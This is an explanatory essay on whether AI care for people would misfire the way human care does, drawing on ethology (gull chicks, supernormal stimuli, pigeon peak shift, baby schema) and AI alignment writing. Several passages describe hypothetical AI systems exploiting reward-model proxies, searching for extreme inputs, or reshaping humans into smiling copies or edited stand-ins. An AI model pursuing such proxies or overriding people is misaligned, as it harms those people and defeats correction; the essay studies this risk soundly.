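# Evolved Care Triggered by Cues and Learned Care Based on Concepts: Does the Difference Matter for AI?

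## The argument and the terms it uses

People feel tender and protective toward their children, and they can feel the same way toward things that are neither children nor alive. The robot dog AIBO looked plainly mechanical, though it had a rounded, puppy-like body, flapping ears and a wagging tail. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* reports that many owners described theirs as a beloved pet or even a member of the family. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that an AI system that develops a kind of care for people might similarly settle for a distorted stand-in for them.

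In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, writes that an AI that cares about humans will leave them alive provided it enjoys having them around more than "whatever plethora of puppets it could build by disassembling your body". *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes, among other possibilities, an AI that preserves humanity but first edits it to suit its own taste, much as nature lovers with enough power might edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. Yudkowsky and Soares offer such cases as illustrations, but they expect that an AI would not come to care even this much.

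Others see parental feeling as a model to copy. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it does not threaten humanity. If a robot dog can trigger maternal instincts in people, it matters whether it would also trigger an artificial version of them.

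### Why the robot dog may be a poor guide

A *cue* is a simple perceptible feature, such as a round face or large eyes, that a detector responds to. *Cue-triggered care* is nurturing that cues set off, whether or not a child or person is there. *Concept-mediated care* depends on a judgement that something falls under a learned concept, such as "person". Care *misfires* when it goes to something other than what evolution or training shaped it to serve. In these terms, the case against reading AI's future off the robot dog is this:

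1. Human care misfires because it runs on crude innate cues.
2. A model that learns from human language acquires a rich concept of a person.
3. The model's concern may attach to that concept.
4. So the misfires of human care are weak evidence about how an AI's care would go.

Evolution probably had to rely on cues because genes build a brain before that brain has any concepts, and it is hard to see how they could specify in advance where a concept such as "my daughter" will later form. A link from the eyes to a feeling is much easier to build. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about food in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of their supplement. Our ancestors had to eat long before anyone understood metabolism, so natural selection connected the taste of sugar, not the concept of nutrition, to the brain's reward system. Sweetness served as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in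 for what is really wanted. It stopped being a reliable sign of nutrition once people could make food sweeter than anything their ancestors had eaten.

The order is different in an AI that learns from language. It acquires concepts early, and much of the training that shapes what it pursues comes later, when a motive can attach to a concept it already has.

The conclusion is modest. Someone could accept all four steps and still expect an AI's care to go badly wrong for reasons unrelated to puppies or babies.

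### How a machine learns a category

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, researchers repeatedly run examples through it, measure how wrong its outputs are, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. A *classifier* is a learned function that scores how well an input fits a category, and many classifiers are neural networks.

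In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky retells a story, which may not be true, about a classifier. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photos without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

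Yudkowsky calculates that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{(2^{65536})}$ ways to sort all of them into "tank" and "no tank". A hundred labelled photos still leave $2^{(2^{65536}-100)}$ of those ways open, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a network learns. That also depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning the way it generalises from examples, though the calculation does not show that this bias is bad.

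A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a passage. It first learns to do this from a very large body of writing, in a stage called *pretraining*. People wrote that text, and much of it is about people, so representing what people are like helps the model predict it. *Fine-tuning* is later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers often fine-tune with a *reward model*, a second network that learns to score how good a response is from people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score is a proxy too, because it stands in for the quality of a response, and a response can score highly without being good.

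All of this training changes weights. It is also possible to hold the weights still and change the input, and much of the evidence on the other side of the debate comes from doing that. Let $f(x)$ be the score that a trained classifier gives to an input $x$, say an image. *Gradient ascent on an input* repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

where $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest, and $\eta$ sets how big a step to take. Someone can start from random noise, repeat the step many times, and finish with an image that the classifier scores very highly as a dog. Nothing in the procedure requires the image to look like a dog. An *extreme input* is an input of this kind, one that a search has found and that gets a very high score from a learned function, often higher than any natural example.

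### The reply

The reply accepts that an AI may have a rich concept of a person and denies that this makes its care safe:

1. Learned functions, including whatever a model uses to recognise persons, also have extreme inputs.
2. A capable agent that pursues what its concept scores highest may seek those inputs out, and may be able to make them real.
3. So care that is attached to a learned concept of a person could still end at a distorted stand-in.

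This adds a different kind of evidence, from machines, but does not restore the robot dog as evidence. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. The machine evidence still resembles the human case. Researchers in animal behaviour use the term *supernormal stimulus* for an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object it resembles. An extreme input to a learned system looks like the same thing, but whether it is the same is a large part of the dispute.

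The online post *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used to Create Aligned AIs* discusses RLHF, which is fine-tuning on human feedback, usually with a reward model. It argues that evolution had no simple way to increase humans' concern for genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models, it says, have some understanding of kindness, so training should in principle be able to find and strengthen it. But it also warns that very small differences between the model's idea of kindness and ours could be fatal once a powerful enough agent optimises for it. It therefore advises aiming for an AI that accepts correction rather than one that pursues kindness.

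Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, would ruin the result. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that learned concepts are so delicate. Grace answers that faces are fragile by the same standard, since a face with no nose hardly looks like a face, yet systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values as well as these systems learn faces might carry them out better than we do.

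I̶t is a fair point about ordinary cases.

A face generator, though, produces typical faces, and nobody asks it for the most face-like image possible. The reply is about what an agent finds when it searches for the maximum.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A dispute between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky shows how people argue past each other on this subject. In 2001 Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more for dramatic effect than for truth, arguing that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley-faces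 from human faces.

Most of that exchange is about what the detector responds to. Hibbard is right that a network can learn the distinction from examples. Yudkowsky answers that nobody will have provided any. The training photos contain no molecular smiley-faces, so a category that includes them fits the photos just as well as one that leaves them out.

A machine's motive can be tied to the wrong thing even if its detector makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the machine's concept of a smile agrees with Hibbard's about every human expression. A superintelligence could then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them, because its motive is tied to smiles, while Hibbard wanted happiness.

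A system can also have an excellent concept without being motivated by it. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* distinguishes knowing what "helpfulness" means from being moved by it. A commenter on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* gives a human example. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', which is a very good measure of genetic success. Yet evolution left people with a mix of weaker motives, such as comfort, status and delight in small children, and no overriding wish for grandchildren. A reply in the same thread was that our ancestors may have had the thought but been unable to turn it into plans that worked. Either way, having the concept was not enough to make it the motive, so an AI could have a concept of a person without its concern attaching to that concept.

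How hard the agent searches also matters. Yudkowsky expects Hibbard's machine to behave well while it is weak, because it can then get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later it has the same detector and motive but far more ways to act on them. Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong motives would be disastrous in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, but thinks developers can aim instead for systems that follow instructions and reject options for seizing power. Carlsmith also points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples fool them.

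People search as well, though often someone else does it for them. AIBO's designers had already looked for ways to make the machine more lovable to its owners, and even timed its pauses so that it seemed to deliberate.

The disanalogy concerns detectors and motives and doesn't cover search. The reply depends on search, because an extreme input does no harm if nobody looks for it and it never turns up by chance.

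### Who has argued for what

The two numbered arguments are reconstructions. Their parts come from named authors, who were often writing about something other than care for people. Carlsmith's examples of concepts that AIs acquire early are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and Carlsmith's contrast with evolution is about genetic fitness, a concept no human had until recently. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* comes closer to care for people, because its example is kindness.

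The claim that human care misfires because it relies on crude cues has the least support from these writers. Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument about taste, but they explain kindness differently. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a template, and that they came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to model people from the outside. If that guess is right, human care never depended on cues alone, and an AI would lack one of the sources of human care.

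The table lists the steps with their nearest named sources and the later sections that test them.

| Step | Nearest named source | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Human care misfires because it runs on crude innate cues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, for taste | *How fixed cues trigger care and why responses overshoot*; *How human care becomes attached to known people* |
| A model that learns from language acquires a rich concept of a person | Carlsmith, for helpfulness and honesty | *What a language model learns about persons* |
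| The model's concern may attach to that concept | Carlsmith; *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, for kindness | *How training connects a concept to what a model pursues* |
| Human misfires are weak evidence about AI | Reconstruction | *What the comparison supports* |
| Learned functions also have extreme inputs | Yudkowsky, in an early form | *Extreme inputs in image classifiers*; *Extreme inputs in learned models of preference* |
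| A capable agent may seek those inputs out | Yudkowsky; *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* | *What happens when an agent searches for the highest score* |
| Concept-mediated care could still end at a stand-in | Reconstruction | *What the comparison supports* |

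## How fixed cues trigger care and why responses overshoot

The idea that crude innate cues trigger care goes back to ethologists, biologists who studied animal behavior in natural conditions, especially Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. Their experiments explain well why an animal responds to a simple dummy. It is less clear that they explain why an animal sometimes prefers an exaggerated dummy to the real thing, because animals also prefer exaggerated stimuli after ordinary training.

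### Cue, releasing mechanism, response

According to the ethologists, an innate response begins when a feature of the scene reaches the animal's senses. A mechanism in the nervous system picks out that feature, ignores the rest, and triggers a particular piece of behaviour. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) called the feature a sign stimulus, or cue, and the mechanism an innate releasing mechanism. Nobody had found such a mechanism in a brain, but Tinbergen inferred it from behaviour. Different innate reactions depended on different cues, so he reasoned that the animal had to contain something tuned to each.

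The three-spined stickleback was the main example. In spring the male turns red underneath, takes a territory and drives other males out. Tinbergen and colleagues put models into more than twenty occupied territories. Some had an accurate shape but no red belly, and others were crude shapes painted red below. The owners attacked the red ones much more intensely, and the exact shape made little difference. A male that had grown up without seeing another stickleback responded to the same cues, which is the evidence that the mechanism is innate.

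Each response also has its own cues. Males fought a model held head down, which is the threat posture, but showed the same model the way to the nest when it was held head up. A swollen belly, which marks a female full of eggs, had no effect on fighting but greatly increased courtship. Tinbergen reports overfeeding live males until their bellies swelled, after which other males courted them.

The ornithologist David Lack found similar results in robins. A robin defending its territory would attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown. The robin's detector responds to red feathers and little else. This seldom harms the robin, because a patch of red feathers in its territory nearly always belongs to another robin.

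A more surprising failure, which none of these animals showed, is to prefer a dummy to the real thing. This happens in parental behaviour too. Gerard Baerends, who studied under Tinbergen, made about two hundred fake eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls paid little attention to colour or spots. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but if an egg was big and had rounded corners, a gull would do everything it could to get it back into the nest.

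### The gull chick and the red rod

The best-known supernormal stimulus acts on chicks rather than parents. A young herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In the 1930s Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow. Tinbergen recounts that two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator also strongly preferred the red patch.

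Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck extended this work in a 1950 paper, showing newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads to find out which features prompted pecking. The most effective stimulus was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looks very little like a gull (Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*).

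Textbook accounts make this research look tidier than it was. In an early experiment Tinbergen varied the colour of the patch, and the chicks pecked most at a black one. He put this down to a mistake in the design, since he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the numbers to compensate. He reported the correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by his books of 1951 and 1953, according to a news report quoted in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, an online photo journal.

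The original data sheets stayed in Leiden, where Carel ten Cate later worked on them. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that students on one of his courses suggested repeating the experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, did so in two ways, using replicas of the old models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, the chicks did not respond to it most. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks did. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw too much of, so Tinbergen had guessed his error correctly, though he never ran the experiment that would have proved it.

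That settles the colour of the patch but does not explain the response to the rod, which Ross-Smith investigated in a related species, the lesser black-backed gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a newly hatched chick sees its parent's bill from below, so the bill looks narrow and the red patch looks long. Ross-Smith tested this on 31 incubator-hatched chicks, averaging about 23 hours old. Each saw the rod, a card model of a gull's head in profile and another of the head from underneath. The results gave the suggestion little support. There was better evidence that the rod resembles food, since chicks chose food items that were thin, red or striped, as some worms are. Earlier work by Conover and Miller, which Ross-Smith cites, also supports the food explanation. Chicks in that work peeped at model heads but were relatively silent at rods, even while pecking them vigorously.

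The rod is the most famous example of a supernormal parent, but if it looks like a worm, chicks may peck at it because of a second innate preference rather than because it exaggerates a parent's features. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that this preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works and has never served any purpose.

### Infant faces

Lorenz proposed in 1943 that people have a releasing mechanism of this kind for babies. He thought a set of features, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, triggered instinctive behaviour such as taking a child into one's arms. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* lists these features, which include a large head relative to the body, large eyes set low in the face, and round, protruding cheeks.

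Lorenz made his list from observation. Kawaguchi, in the review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, points out that he measured nothing and that researchers have since used "baby schema" loosely, some of them for infant faces in general. This matters because a person who warms to a photograph of a baby may be responding to the shape of the face or to the fact that it is a baby. An experiment can separate the two only if it changes the shape of the face while still showing a baby.

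In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues measured six facial proportions in photographs of 40 infants. They then made two altered versions of 17 of the photographs and kept the originals. One version had a rounder face, higher forehead, larger eyes, and smaller nose and mouth, and the other was changed in the opposite direction. The more babyish faces averaged 1.0 standard deviation above the norm, and the less babyish ones averaged 1.1 below it.

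The researchers recruited 122 undergraduates. After exclusions, 62 rated how cute each of the 51 faces was, and another 44 rated how much each infant made them want to take care of it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. On both questions, the babyish versions scored higher than the unaltered ones, which scored higher than the less babyish ones. Men and women did not differ in their cuteness ratings. On caretaking, women rated the babyish faces above the unaltered ones, but men did not (p = 0.42). The men's wish to provide care apparently levelled off at an ordinary baby's face.

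In a second experiment, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect in the brain. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, they showed the 51 faces to 16 women without children, aged 20 to 28, in an fMRI scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps the brain anticipate reward, was higher for the babyish faces than for the unaltered ones (p < 0.05) or the less babyish ones (p < 0.001). It did not differ significantly between the unaltered and less babyish faces.

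The women in the scanner rated cuteness but did not report whether they wanted to provide care, so the link from reward activity to care is partly an inference. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces in nulliparous women* (Bos, Spencer and Montoya, 2018) provides some of the missing evidence. In 23 women without children, activity in reward areas while they viewed infant faces was related to how motivated they said they were to care for children.

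These experiments isolate the cue well. Every face was an infant's, so the judgement "this is a baby" stayed the same, but the wish to provide care changed with a few facial measurements. Two parts of the claim about human care still lack enough support. The first is that the response is innate. Glocker and colleagues say they cannot determine from their study how much of the response comes from natural selection and how much from culture. They cite evidence that infants respond to the schema at four months, which suggests an evolved basis, but also evidence that experience changes the response, and all 16 women had some experience of looking after children.

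The experiments show that care responds to cues, but they also leave open whether it overshoots, responding more strongly to features more exaggerated than any real baby's. To keep the faces looking normal, the researchers held every proportion within two standard deviations of the average, so no face was more babyish than a real baby's could be.

### Why a response can peak outside the natural range

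In gulls, at least, it does happen, and evolution might seem to have been careless in letting it. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, gave the standard explanation, which is that selection never penalised responses to extremes that did not occur. It can be put in a formula. Let $x$ be the size of an egg-like object, $p(x)$ how often a gull meets an object of that size, $r(x)$ how strongly the gull responds to it, and $L$ the cost in offspring of responding with that strength. The total cost is

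$$C = \int p(x)\, L\big(r(x), x\big)\, dx .$$

Where $p(x)$ is zero, the response to $x$ doesn't affect how well the animal does. If an island has no eggs the size of a football, a gull that would abandon its clutch for one does as well as a gull that would not.

This explains why selection doesn't remove an overshoot, but not why the overshoot occurs. A response that selection doesn't act on could just as easily fall to nothing, so something has to push it in one direction. If most of the things a gull shouldn't sit on are smaller than its eggs, such as pebbles and bits of shell, then "the bigger, the better" would work for everything a gull meets, and it is simpler than a rule with an upper limit. The same rule would favour Baerends' giant eggs, which are larger than any natural egg.

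Selection can start to act against an excessive response once exaggerated cues occur in nature. Ross-Smith mentions the young cuckoo as a likely but contested case. Its large, colourful mouth and intense begging may stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do. If a host species loses enough broods this way, selection can act against the parents' response.

This explanation requires only a detector tuned on a limited range of cases, where most of the cases it should reject lie to one side of those it should accept. Genes come into it only as the place where the rule is stored. Training an animal can produce the same situation in a few weeks.

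### Peak shift in pigeons

Tinbergen wrote that only innate behaviour depends on isolated cues, and that many if not all conditioned reactions depend on a quite different kind of stimulus. If that were completely right, an animal that had learned to respond to something should respond most strongly to that thing.

In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. One group saw only this light during training. Each of the other groups also saw a second light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, and got no food for pecking at it. Hanson then stopped the food and showed all the birds a range of wavelengths. Those trained only on the rewarded light pecked most at 550. Those that had learned to tell it from a light of similar wavelength pecked most at about 540, which was further from the unrewarded light and had never earned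 them food.

Psychologists call this *peak shift*. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as widely and consistently reported in laboratory animals. Stevenson (1966) tested 24 pigeons and found it again in some, whose responses peaked at 538 and 544 nanometres instead of 550.

Kenneth Spence worked out an explanation in the 1930s, before Hanson's data existed. An abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club lists the shift among the predictions that later experiments confirmed. Spence supposed that reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Non-reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's behavior depends on the tendency to respond minus the tendency to hold back.

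Take a rewarded light at 550 nanometres and an unrewarded one at 560. Let excitation be a bell curve centred on 550 with height 1, and inhibition a bell curve centred on 560 with height 0.5, both with a width (standard deviation) of 15:

$$E(\lambda)=e^{-(\lambda-550)^2/(2\cdot 15^2)}, \qquad I(\lambda)=0.5\,e^{-(\lambda-560)^2/(2\cdot 15^2)}$$

The response is $R(\lambda)=E(\lambda)-I(\lambda)$.

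| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The maximum falls at about 545.2 nanometres, a light that the bird never saw in training. Excitation peaks at 550, so a small step to a shorter wavelength barely reduces it. Inhibition is still rising towards 560 at that point, so the same step reduces inhibition by more. The maximum must shift in this way whenever inhibition is still rising at the rewarded stimulus. If the unrewarded light is moved to 590, inhibition at 550 is close to zero and the maximum shifts by only about half a nanometre.

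Spence's subtraction correctly predicts the direction of the peak shift but not the height of the peak. Subtracting inhibition from excitation can only lower the response curve, so the shifted peak should be lower than the peak for a bird that never had an unrewarded light. In Hanson's data it was higher, so some process missing from Spence's model must raise the rate of pecking.

The overshoot here is also small. The response peaks 5 nanometres beyond the rewarded light and falls to about half its maximum by 530 nanometres, because both curves are bell-shaped and fall away on either side of their peaks. A rule such as "the bigger, the better" has no such limit. Livesey and McLaren found that as their participants received more information during the test, they switched from judging by physical similarity to following a rule they could put into words. Whether this reduces the overshoot depends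 on the rule, since "choose the greener one" leads to more overshoot than similarity ever would, while "choose the one that matches the sample" leads to none.

### Preferences that nobody selected for

In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak studied the same problem from an evolutionary angle, using small neural networks to model the part of a female bird that recognises males. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* reports that the input represented a male with a tail of a certain length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. A procedure that mimicked natural selection trained the network, so its ability to recognise males was inherited rather than learned within its lifetime.

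The trained networks recognised the intended males, but they also responded more strongly to some males with exaggerated features, although nothing in the procedure had rewarded them for doing so. Biologists call such a preference *hidden* because it has no effect until the right stimulus appears. If a mutation then gives a male a tail that triggers a stronger response, he gets more mates, and males evolve towards the preference that already existed.

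Ross-Smith describes a real parallel in frogs. Females of one species prefer calls with an extra note at the end, although males of that species never add one. The preference seems to have existed before the note did.

The simulations are limited evidence, because a network of a few dozen units lacks most of what a bird's visual system does. Its response to an exaggerated tail may not match peak shift or the gull's response to a giant egg in any detail. But the simulations do show that an overshoot needs no special machinery, such as an instinct for exaggeration. Tuning a recogniser to tell some things from others was enough. The networks were tuned by a form of selection, and Hanson's pigeons by food rewards.

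### What innateness adds

Ross-Smith notes that some researchers now treat supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same phenomenon, but prefers to see a continuum from responses that need no experience to responses that depend on it. On either view, the claim that human care misfires because it relies on crude innate cues has to be split into one about innate responses and one about learned responses.

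A robin that attacks a tuft of feathers has a detector that checks too few features, and there innateness is a good part of the explanation. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Alfred Seitz on cichlid fish, which Tinbergen reports. A male that had grown up alone would court something as simple as a silvery ball. Males that had grown up with other fish never courted a model of any kind, however accurate. Living among real females had replaced a crude detector with a much better one. (It did nothing of the kind for fighting, where the isolated male and the normal ones responded to the same dummies.)

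Innateness explains little about why a gull prefers a giant egg, because pigeons do something similar with a colour they learned in the laboratory. Overshoot comes from discriminating between things when those to be rejected all lie on one side of those to be accepted. So learning a concept does not by itself prevent overshoot, and a richer concept prevents it only if it includes some knowledge of where the category ends.

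An overshoot is harder to correct when the response is innate. In the worked example, adding a second unrewarded light at 540 nanometres, as strong as the one at 560, balances the first and returns the peak to exactly 550. A trainer can plan that in an afternoon and carry it out in a few weeks of sessions. Natural selection can correct an overshoot only after the extreme cue has appeared in nature and done damage for generations. Many animals' responses are partly innate and partly learned. Ross-Smith's gull chicks, for example, would at first peck at a wide range of objects, then adjusted quickly to what they met.

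The pigeon's overshoot is easy to correct, though, because the light in this experiment varies in only one respect, so two unrewarded examples are enough to prevent overshoot in both directions. A photograph varies in thousands of respects, and a classifier trained on photographs can overshoot along any combination of them that its training examples didn't cover.

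## How human care becomes attached to known people

Most parents love a daughter no less as her face loses its roundness, and they still care about her when she is far away. If only cues triggered their care, it would weaken as her face changed and stop whenever she left the room. Their care must therefore depend partly on a concept of her as a particular person. How this comes about is harder to explain, because the parents' genes were fixed decades before they met her.

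### What genes can wire up in advance

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The engineers can expect the AI to form a concept of a tree as it learns, but they can't know before training which of its circuits will hold that concept. So they can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't specify a brain circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death or about their family.

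Sensory input is different because genes can determine in advance where nerve fibres from the eye go. Turner readily accepts that genes could connect a cute-face detector to those fibres and make it trigger reward, which is all the baby schema requires. Feelings about anything more abstract would then have to develop from simple innate circuits and learning.

Genes could direct a circuit to the concept of a person if that concept ended up in roughly the same place in every brain, but Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept would miss it in people born blind. If that circuit were an important source of care, people born blind would care less about others, and they don't.

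This rules out only a circuit that checks a fixed location. Turner allowed that evolution might have found a cleverer way to detect thoughts about other people, but gave it less than a 4% chance. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%. Turner later lowered this to 3%, partly because of criticism that ethology received in the 1950s. Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate, and his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research tracing it back to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour "innate" explains nothing about how it develops. These percentages are Turner's personal judgements.

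### Stored examples and bodily signals

Several people who commented on Turner's argument thought that genes could reach a learned concept indirectly. One suggested that genes could store examples, such as ten compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some innate process could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect it to a reward. The pictures would only have to activate the tree neuron more strongly than any other, even if they didn't define exactly what counts as a tree.

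The commenter thought this could work even for death. Genes might pick it out as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to do anything. Someone else objected that ideas of death vary widely between cultures, and that children often have to learn from adults that a dead person isn't just asleep or far away. The commenter replied that even people who believe in ghosts know a dead lion can't kill them, and that this was what mattered for survival.

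Another suggestion, closer to parental care, was that the brain could store the face a baby sees most often, or the faces of people who smell faintly of amniotic fluid, and connect those faces to reward. The first method would also work for adoptive parents, who are not genetic relatives. Turner agreed that genes could do this but denied that it would locate the concept of *family*. That seems right, but a baby who becomes attached to the most familiar face will nearly always become attached to a parent, which is nearly enough for natural selection to favor the mechanism.

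The other main reply appealed to bodily signals. Long before mammals had a cortex, the brain's outer layer where much learning takes place, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating. On this view, the cortex learned, among other things, to predict the bodily signals those circuits control, so many of its concepts are connected to them from the start. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear response. Turner admitted that the original argument should have said more about this, but asked what evidence shows that genes can influence *abstract* concepts in this way. Turner also didn't see how bodily signals would make it easier to produce love for one's family.

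### A crude detector that hands over to a learned one

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks that evolution did find a general solution. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell calls it correlation-guided *proxy matching*. For a newly hatched chick it would go like this:

1. An innate circuit in an older part of the brain responds to a crude pattern, such as something large that moves and stays nearby.
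2. A newer part of the brain learns to represent whatever the chick experiences. One of its circuits comes to respond to the mother, although genes could not have determined which one.
3. During a critical period early in life, the innate circuit and the mother circuit are often active together. This correlation allows the innate circuit to connect to the learned one.
4. The mother circuit keeps improving with experience, and the chick's behaviour comes to depend on it instead of the crude detector.

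A made-up example shows how crude the first circuit can be. Take a thousand moments from the chick's first days. The hen is in view for 400 of them and moving in 300. A farmer is in view for another 20, always moving. The innate circuit fires at anything large that moves, so it fires 320 times. For two circuits $a$ and $b$ that are each either on or off, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{P(a \text{ and } b) - P(a)\,P(b)}{\sqrt{P(a)\,(1-P(a))\,P(b)\,(1-P(b))}}$$

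The crude innate circuit has a correlation of 0.75 with a learned circuit for the hen and 0.21 with one for the farmer. The farmer sets off the innate circuit every time and the hen only three times in four, but the hen's correlation is much higher because she accounts for most of the firing. So an innate circuit that makes many mistakes can still correlate best with the right concept.

The chick's crude detector connects to the wrong learned concept if the chick hatches in an incubator and sees only the farmer. Young birds have *imprinted* on people, and even on gliders, and followed them as they would a parent. By then the bird may recognise this farmer very accurately, and it isn't mistaking the farmer for a hen. The error lies in which concept the detector connected to.

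Human babies seem to learn about faces in a similar way. In 1991 the psychologists Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed that this involves two processes. The first is present at birth and turns a newborn's eyes towards anything arranged roughly like a face. The second, in the cortex, learns from what the baby then looks at, and takes over during the first months. The first process responds even to crude likenesses, since newborns will follow a paddle with three dark blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth. The second depends on the right experience. Children born with dense cataracts can have trouble telling faces apart years after surgery has restored their sight, and babies who see only human faces gradually lose an early ability to tell one monkey's face from another's.

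Turner was not persuaded that imprinting refutes the original argument, because genes can detect a large moving object through the senses. Cannell emphasizes that this crude detector leads to a learned concept, but grants that it does so only if the animal's early surroundings are fairly normal. They disagree less about what happens than about whether it counts as the genome reaching a concept. Proxy matching is a plausible account of imprinting, but the evidence that human love works this way is much weaker and consists mainly of failures that look similar. For instance, one commenter on a related discussion suggested that if someone spends most of the day with a cute animal, their brain may come to treat it as their child.

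A further difficulty came up in an online exchange about proxy matching. A cat recogniser trained on labels from a poor cat detector, which sometimes labels other things as cats, could learn the detector's mistakes. One participant suggested that the brain accepts only things that the crude detector picks out and that also closely resemble what the cortex has learned to expect. A stuffed cat might fool the detector, but the recogniser would reject it as too unlike any cat it had learned from. If brains do work like this, the learned concept includes some of the knowledge of where a category ends that a gull lacks when it tries to sit on a giant egg.

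### Caring about someone who is out of sight

Turner and a colleague, Quintin Pope, propose an explanation that doesn't require an innate circuit to find a matching concept. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates it with a friend's smile. Seeing the smile produces reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this creates a lasting influence on the person's choices involving the friend.

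In an experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with a reward for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. This gives some support to the idea that care can become attached to one individual through learning, even if that person's face is no cuter than anyone else's.

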